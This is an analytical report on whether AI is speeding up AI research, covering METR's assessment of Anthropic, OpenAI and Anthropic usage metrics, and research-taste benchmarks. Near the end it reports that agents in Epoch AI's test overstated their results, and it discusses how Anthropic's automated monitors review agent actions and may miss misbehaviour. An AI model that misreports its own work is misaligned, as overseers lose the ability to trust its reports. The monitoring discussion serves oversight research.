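This makes the historical estimates of *r* less decisive. In Trammell's model, software alone still produces no explosion if *r* is below 1, and it may not produce one even if *r* is above 1.

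Coordination is one reason for the ceiling, because a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. They have some advantages over people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

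The other reason is that some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a project has ten steps, each needing a day of thought and then a day-long experiment that depends on the previous result. One researcher would finish in 20 days. A million researchers could explore far more ideas at every step, but if the project needs all ten steps, it would still take them 20 days. A single researcher who thinks 50 times as fast would finish in just over ten days, almost all of it spent on experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

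The thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* combines both advantages. It compares an ordinary AI company with one that has the same computing power but 50 times as many researchers, all world-class and thinking 50 times as fast. The second company does 2,500 times as much thinking, before counting the difference in quality, but the best guess is that it would progress only about 20 times as fast. This estimate is an intuition rather than a measurement, and it accounts for the shortage of compute for experiments as well as limits on parallel work.

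Nobody has measured Trammell's ceiling, and he says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise it. Until someone runs such a test, the ceiling is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on millions of copies, but it does not show that progress would be slow. Trammell notes that AI researchers could also become smarter, which would help even if adding more of them did not.

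### Shorter training runs

A company can shorten its rounds by using more efficient methods to train an equally capable model faster, rather than a better one in the same time. Lee estimates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta has enough computing power for 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. If developers could split one such run across all the centre's chips, it would take little more than a day. Leading runs still take months because companies use their extra chips and better methods to train more capable models.

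Faster progress would encourage shorter training runs. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g*, and a run cannot adopt improvements after it starts, the run that produces the best model by a given date lasts 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, which gives the limit of about nine months on useful training runs. If the continuous rate of algorithmic improvement were ten times as high, the limit would be about one month. Rounds would then shrink roughly in step with progress, as singular growth requires, until they reached a physical minimum.

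In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much this approach slows acceleration. His median estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is much larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly, because the company needs two doublings where one would have been enough.

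That calculation assumes that runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also models a company that automates research suddenly, while its training runs are still long:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With runs that start at 30 days | With runs that start at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

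Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs become shorter beforehand or companies find large improvements that need no retraining. Even these estimates may be too short. The model may understate the delay from building each new system from scratch, because it is continuous and the company in it keeps adding to its original training run. Both calculations also depend on splitting training across more chips, but part of every run is a series of computations that have to happen in order.

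### Improving the same model repeatedly

Companies can also avoid a new pretraining run by improving a finished model through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI did this for 18 months. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, o1, o3 and the early GPT-5 models all used GPT-4o as their base. The gains were large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

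Post-training helps explain why new models appear more often than companies could train them from scratch. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, seven models set new records between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and June 2026, at intervals of three to nine weeks. OpenAI released four of them within 19 weeks. A Nikkei report carried by Sina, *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), put the average gap between new American and Chinese models since April at 44 days, a third of the earlier figure.

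These gaps are not generation times, because several companies release models in turn, each company can have several models in development at once, and a new model may have contributed nothing to the next. But the gaps suggest that a useful round of improvement can be much shorter than a full training run. A three-month run therefore limits the pace of improvement less than it first appears to, at least while post-training keeps producing large gains.

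It is unclear how long post-training can keep driving improvement. Epoch AI says that scaling it up takes a lot of testing and experimentation, especially on larger and newer models, so it needs time and compute too. Ord adds that reinforcement learning may stop helping on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. OpenAI went back to improving its pretraining. Because so little of this can be inferred from release dates, Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

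## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company is improving its models, because employees can use a model before the public does and some models are never released. METR used internal records, which also cover unreleased models, to find that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The public evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Most of the evidence that AI caused the speedup is secret.

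### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Donations fund its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

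The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that unreleased models are dated by when they became available to most Anthropic employees, which places them on the same timeline as the models customers can buy. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

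Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

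### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
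| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The alternatives differ mainly in their assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so the size of a model's improvement from passing easy tests to passing hard ones depends on how far apart the analyst places those tests. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot rule out 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

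The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep in the analysis of Anthropic's models alone. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other developers would understate Anthropic's progress. METR does not choose between these explanations.

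Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025. A slow baseline makes an ordinary year look fast.

Evidence from the unreleased internal models favours a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump in progress with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR also judged that the unreleased models made a one-time jump less likely.

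Some well-informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast that AI would speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The result surprised sceptics inside the field, which is mild evidence that nobody designed the analysis to produce it, but better data is still needed. Two weeks after the assessment came out, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

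### How much of it METR attributes to AI

Growth in training compute drives AI progress, but it could have caused the acceleration only if training runs had started growing faster than before. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, including separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration.

That leaves everything else that could improve a model, including more researchers, more experiments, new training methods and help from AI. METR had no experiment that could separate their effects. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

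If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). The AI Futures Project took the same figure from the assessment. Using the estimate of 1.4 instead, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

In the interviews that METR could describe, people gave different explanations for the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. They told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although they saw "signs of life". So if AI caused most of the acceleration, it did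 so mainly by helping people.

An exact percentage may also be impossible in principle, because the causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI lets researchers write experiments twice as fast, and their company buys twice as many chips to run them. Without the AI, the extra chips might sit idle, and without the chips, the extra experiments would wait in a queue, so most of the speedup could reasonably be attributed to either one.

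### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed them because they could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

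Readers can see the AECI estimates and how they change under other assumptions, but not why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. They also cannot check the important finding, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottlenecks would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even the full evidence might not settle these questions, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

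METR's account is more trustworthy because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could tell readers when a redaction mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

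Anthropic seems to be secretive about the speed of research in particular. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different kind of risk for METR, and Anthropic removed nothing from it, although it could have redacted or even vetoed the review. The comparison is loose because that review was much lighter and used only Anthropic's internal report, but it fits Anthropic's explanation that the redactions protect methods rivals could copy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

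### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

A doubling has practical consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version in effect from 8 July 2026, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is an observed or expected doubling of speed, with AI as a plausible cause. The policy requires only weak evidence that AI is the cause, so Anthropic could reach the threshold even if METR's guess of 80% were much too high.

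In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate, meaning better models no longer got noticeably better scores.

METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less reassuring. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the speed of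 AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

METR had made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had appeared since, but thought the report did not support it. The report's main evidence was a staff survey with few participants and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. By October, METR believed it had found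 such an acceleration.

Within days, Anthropic changed its position, saying in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Ajeya Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. For the same reason, the announcement adds little independent support for a measured doubling.

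### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, draws a more dramatic conclusion from it. If AI has doubled the overall speed of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up the researchers far more than that. The argument has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside training compute. Doubling the overall speed takes algorithmic progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
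2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, alongside experiments. If both matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Cotra means faster researchers rather than more of them, as if ten days passed for each researcher during every day in the outside world.

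The first step depends on how much of past progress came from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and software supplied a share *s* of past progress, algorithmic progress has to speed up by 1 + (overall speed − 1)/*s*. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 times therefore implies that software supplied between half and two thirds. Other estimates put its share closer to a third, which would require algorithms to improve 4 times as fast. Squaring the result gives the labour needed at the start of the acceleration:

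| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software supplied two thirds of past progress | Half | One third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2.1x | 2.6x | 3.6x |
| 1.7x | 4.2x | 5.8x | 9.6x |
| 2x | 6.3x | 9x | 16x |

The top row uses the estimate from all developers' models, and the middle row uses METR's main estimate, both after applying the 80%. Depending on which estimate we trust, the labour uplift could be from about 2 to about 10 before we reach the third step. This step also assumes that a point on the capabilities index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute, which is hard to confirm for the newest models because the benchmarks are saturating.

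Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, a middle position in the dispute over whether labour can replace experiments. At that value, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 9 times the labour. It takes about 6 times at 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates, and about 22 times at 0.71, a typical value for factories. At 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because extra labour can at most double the speed. If AI has more than doubled the speed of algorithmic progress at Anthropic by adding labour alone, the most pessimistic views of the compute bottleneck are wrong.

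But labour may not have been the only input to grow faster. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its earlier trend implied, Cotra's formula would require half as much labour, or 2 to 4.5 times instead of 4 to 9. AI could also reduce the need for labour by making experiments use less compute, for example by writing code that runs faster on the same chips.

The third step could raise the figure well above 10. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, and AI makes it improve 2.5 times as fast. The faster pace initially takes about 6 times the labour. After three months, the company is four and a half months ahead of its old trend, and efficiency is about 1.5 times as high as it would have been. If the returns to research effort are 1.4, counting labour and experiments together, maintaining the pace then takes about 11 times the labour the company would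 have had on the old trend. After six months, the multiple is about 20.

A required uplift of 20 is hard to believe when AI still cannot make major contributions by itself, so at least one assumption is probably wrong. AI may have contributed less to the acceleration, compute may have contributed more, or the difficulty of finding new ideas may be growing more slowly than the historical estimates imply.

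Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. This is weak support, because the staff figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The employees were also judging how much faster they did their own work, which may not have included the slowest parts of research.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. According to the post, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to be worth that much. A claim of a tenfold gain, made only months later, would be far stronger.

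Cotra is right that if AI caused an overall doubling, labour must have more than doubled. But the size of that increase is much less certain than the match between 10 and 12 suggests. Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which requires the acceleration to keep compounding. METR's main estimate is an average speed over one year, so it cannot show whether progress is still getting faster.

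### Other possible causes

AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared different trend lines on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them. Reasoning models again seemed to be the cause.

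A new training method could therefore have caused the recent acceleration too. However, METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of the faster period that reasoning models brought to the whole industry. Something new would have had to happen in late 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI did matter then, but the details needed to identify them are not public. A new method would probably produce easy gains at first and slower ones later, so this explanation becomes less convincing the longer the fast pace lasts.

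Larger models could also explain the faster progress. If Mythos had needed far more training compute than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, it would have raised the index once, and progress would then have returned to its former speed. METR's finding on training compute and the scores of later internal models are both evidence against this explanation.

Neither finding rules out Tadepalli's explanation of extra compute for research, and Anthropic certainly had more money to spend on compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year.

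Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Some of the extra compute is used to run Claude as a research assistant, which counts as both more compute and more AI labour. The two explanations lead to different predictions only about the compute used for experiments.

If Anthropic had begun to tune its models more heavily for the kinds of tests in AECI, scores would have risen faster than real ability. One of METR's explanations for the 1.4 figure assumes that Anthropic tunes its models less than other companies do, but that doesn't rule out an increase in Anthropic's own tuning after October 2025. The other evidence METR saw may address this, since tuning affects internal training measurements less than it affects benchmark scores.

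### Data that would separate them

The rival causes would leave different traces in a company's records:

| Cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Help from AI | The largest gains in the stages of research where AI does most of the work |
| More compute for experiments | Experiment compute growing faster than before, and slower progress when that growth slows |
| Hiring | Research staff growing faster than before, with gains some months later |
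| A new training method | Rapid gains in one stage of training, followed by a return to the old pace |
| Benchmark tuning | Much slower gains on new tests that the company has never seen |

Anthropic already has most of this information. The most useful addition would be a series showing how its experiment compute has grown since 2024, separate from the compute for final training runs and for running AI assistants. The company could publish growth rates without revealing totals or methods. It would also help to know how much algorithmic progress has sped up at each stage of training, since METR's public assessment gives no acceleration figures for individual stages.

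METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and making models safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Although the check was not meant to explain the acceleration, it could have shown whether capabilities researchers had received a growing share of the company's chips.

Comparable assessments of other companies would test the explanation in a way that Anthropic's records cannot. OpenAI and Google also have capable AI assistants, but they hire at different rates and get new chips at different times. If AI is the main cause, their progress should have sped up as their assistants improved, even when their staff and experiment compute grew no faster than before.

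## How much AI research AI already does

AI can be the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress only if it already does, or greatly speeds up, a large part of the research. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this in 2026. Most count activity that a company can record automatically, such as hours of running time or lines of code. Other researchers have tested directly whether AI can choose good experiments, invent a training method or finish a research project.

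### OpenAI's agent-workdays

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 *agent-workdays* for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by an AI agent. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But the figure measures running time, so it could overstate output: an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the count as one that spends eight hours fixing it. It could also understate output, since an agent may write more code in an hour than a person does in a day.

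A minority of heavy users may account for much of the total. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, while one in ten used more than $7,000, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers rather than its own costs. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI links this to the growing use of Codex, its coding agent, but notes that the company's computing power also grew significantly. Naam points out that the increase in experiments was small compared with the growth in AI use.

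OpenAI sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code was the largest category in January. By August, agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which probably understates planning, because deciding what to study takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for it. Even so, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

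Agents succeeded at more of their tasks in July than in January, according to an AI classifier that graded their sessions. However, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

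Researchers now ask people for help less often, which is better evidence that agents are useful than how long the agents run. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. As far as OpenAI knows, researchers have not taken their questions to another channel staffed by people.

### Anthropic's code figures

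In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from a few percent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The article's introduction gives the baseline for the eightfold figure as 2021–2025 instead of 2024. Including the years before 2024 makes little difference because output per engineer stayed constant through 2024, but including 2025 would raise the baseline because output per engineer began to rise that year.

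The 80% figure covers only code that Anthropic merged into production, not scripts or experimental code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records don't credit Claude with some lines it wrote, and because other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. The eightfold figure supports this. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer merged then, and engineers are unlikely to be typing more by hand now.

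Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Engineers also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had not chosen to put an engineer on those errors for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

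For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful the work is to the person, their team or their managers) in a survey on AI use at work. In a later research note, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI's contributions to research are skewed towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from examples like the 800 fixes.

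### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much *researcher uplift* the eightfold figure implies. Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. In the simplest version of the model:

researcher uplift = (growth in code)^*s* × (growth in other work)^(1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that *s* is one half and that the amount of other work stays the same, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

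This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, but the uplift barely depends on that assumption. If the elasticity were 0.5, researchers would have little use for extra code. They would have written eight times as much only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, which would have freed most of their coding time for other work, and the uplift would be 2.7. If the elasticity were 2, they would have moved most of their time into coding, AI would have made it only about five times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.9.

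There is more doubt about whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a 2025 trial by METR, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers also write programs they barely need, because doing so has become cheap. Both problems reduce the estimate:

| Assumption about the new code | Growth in useful code | Uplift if coding took half of researchers' time | Uplift if it took 30% |
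|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is as useful as before | 8x | 2.8x | 1.9x |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| AI needs 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the code has little value | 2.7x | 1.6x | 1.3x |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the conclusions. The method relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly. If they write extra code because it has become more fun, or because colleagues notice it, the amount of code is a weaker guide to its value. But AI may also help with the other half of the job, which would raise the estimate.

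We can run Cotra's argument in reverse, from researcher uplift to overall progress. If labour has a weight of 55% and experiment compute 45%, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). If software accounts for half of AI progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore coincide with a fairly modest acceleration.

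The size of this last step is also in dispute. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a 40-fold uplift if the observed one was fourfold. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold uplift would be enough.

### What researchers believe about their own speed

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The poll covered only projects that respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they did just because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

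People can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer when allowed to use it, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

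The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers were using tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment later that year with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because some developers declined to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

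In the first trial, the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate. But nobody knows whether this error stays the same size as AI improves, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### From 1% to 26%

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic published its own figures for all three.

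To measure how much of its research AI leads, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no use of AI to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

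By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

This is a very rapid rise, though a measure with a threshold can make gradual improvement look sudden. If Claude was already close to the threshold for leading on many tasks, a modest improvement would have pushed them all past it at about the same time. The 26% also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If the AI-led tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, researchers would get about 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74), before counting AI's help with everything else.

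Another weakness is that Claude graded its own role. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, lists what outsiders would need to trust the result, including a method that all companies share and grading that is checked by a third party or another company's model.

Anthropic reported that automated monitors covered all agent activity in August. They examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, another system that reviewed finished work flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further checks and passed the 50 or so most serious to people. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss a lot. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch misbehaviour that someone has planted or already identified.

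Oversight also affects how fast AI can do research. People read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so this kind of review takes little of their time. If Anthropic required people to read many more, review could slow research. Anthropic had already found in June that people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it.

The compute figures cover the week from 13 to 20 July. Safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute used for the AI-led part of that work. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so these shares do not measure its overall effort on safety. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is among the easiest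 inputs to verify.

However, one week may not be typical. In August, OpenAI restricted where it could run its Astra models because of their hacking abilities. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, and an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### How well AI chooses experiments

The companies' figures show how much work AI does, but not how its research judgement compares with experts'. *TasteVal* tests part of that judgement by measuring how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results when given a problem. Its eight tasks resemble work at AI companies, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the model's own coding skill has little effect on its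 score.

Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and last up to 120 hours overall. For comparison, 24 human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and limits but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match a score the expert reached in 40 has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

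Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, versus every 14 months before that.

Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, but their best results have kept improving at the same pace. If we ignore how much compute the models used, their scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

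*TasteVal* also estimates what the three-month trend would mean for the AI Futures Project's model. The chance that better research judgement alone could drive an explosion would rise from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. This assumes that the trend continues and that the eight tasks represent research at the leading companies. But the tasks are deliberately easy to check and give quick feedback, so progress on them may be faster than on real research.

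Anthropic tested judgement differently, using records of its own research. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. A Claude judge that was shown how the session ended preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier.

These were moments when people had made poor choices, so the comparison favours the models. For another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were poor.

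### Whether AI can invent a method

Epoch AI tested originality more directly by checking whether AI agents could discover a training technique that works as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could succeed with a different technique if it improved performance as much.

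GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, although the agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chips. The agents' reports also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. These models already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of originality.

The comparison covers only one human method, and it may be a little harsh on the AI. Researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked, so a published method is probably better than a typical human attempt. A fairer baseline would include researchers who worked on the same problem and found nothing.

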